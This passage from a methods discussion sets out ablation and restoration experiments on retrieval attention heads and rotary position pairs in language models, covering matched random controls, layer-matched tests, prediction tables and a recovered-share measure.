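where δ_j is the change in token j's score, w_j is its weight before the damage, and t is the target. If weakening the slow pairs lowers this quantity much more than weakening the fast ones at the same dose, the slow pairs were helping the head to select the target. A comparison of accuracies can't separate this from a difference in dose.

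The controls are random sets of 16 whole pairs, adjusted to the same dose. The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen set does more harm than all 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05. With 250 random sets, it is 1/251, or about 0.004.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) examines methods for finding the attention heads that handle images in Qwen3-VL-8B. It compares each selected set of 100 heads with random sets drawn from the same layers. In the tests of whether the model needs the heads, none of the four sets selected using attention at the last token stood out from the random sets. In one case, every random set did at least as well as the selected one. The result for these four sets was the same when they were compared with a second group of random sets, matched for attention as well as layer.

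Control heads should come from the same layers as the retrieval heads, because heads in a layer share their inputs and tend to resemble one another. When Bayram compared the query weights of retrieval heads with those of other heads in Llama-2-7B, a test that treated all heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007, but a test that shuffled the labels only within layers gave 0.43.

During each run, the researcher records how much weight the retrieval heads give to the target word, the other seven words and the attention sink. Accuracy and the weight on the target together narrow down the possible causes of a drop in accuracy.

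| Weight on the target | Accuracy | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The damage may have disrupted the search |
| Holds | Falls | The damage affected a different step |
| Falls | Holds | Other heads found the answer, or enough weight remained |
| Holds | Holds | No sign of a role at this dose |

The three accounts of the slow pairs then make different predictions.

| Account of the slow pairs | Distant word | Nearby word | Order of the last six words |
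|---|---|---|---|
| They serve distant text | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| They match content | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Damaging them harms the model in general | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Under the simple division of labour, damaging the fast pairs should lower accuracy only on the tasks on nearby text. If damaging them in all heads also lowers accuracy at finding the distant word, but damaging them only in the retrieval heads does not, other heads probably prepare the text for the search.

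**Restoration.** Finally, the researcher puts back part of what the damage removed. Restoring all the attention weights of the damaged heads would be pointless, because that simply undoes the damage. It is more useful to restore only the weight on the target, or only the weight on the sink, and rescale the other weights so that they still add up to 1. The recovered share is

(restored accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (intact accuracy − damaged accuracy).

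If accuracy fell from 95 to 40 per cent and restoring the target's weight brought it back to 84, the recovered share would be 0.8. Most of the harm would then have come from lost attention to the target. If restoring the sink's weight had the same effect, the slow pairs would matter largely because they maintain attention to the sink. The effects of the two restorations can overlap, since raising either weight takes weight from the distractors. To check for this, the researcher should also try giving the same amount of weight to an irrelevant token with a small value vector.

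A third restoration adds back the slow pairs' contribution without its rotation, as in the freezing tests. It would be most informative in a model that can read 100,000 tokens, where pair 48 rotates through most of a full circle. If accuracy recovered even there, that would be strong evidence for the content account.

The whole experiment needs repeating in at least one other model family, with the predictions fixed beforehand. Vardhan and Teja matched their perturbations, measured attention and restored the missing signal, but their result for loss still reversed in TinyLlama.
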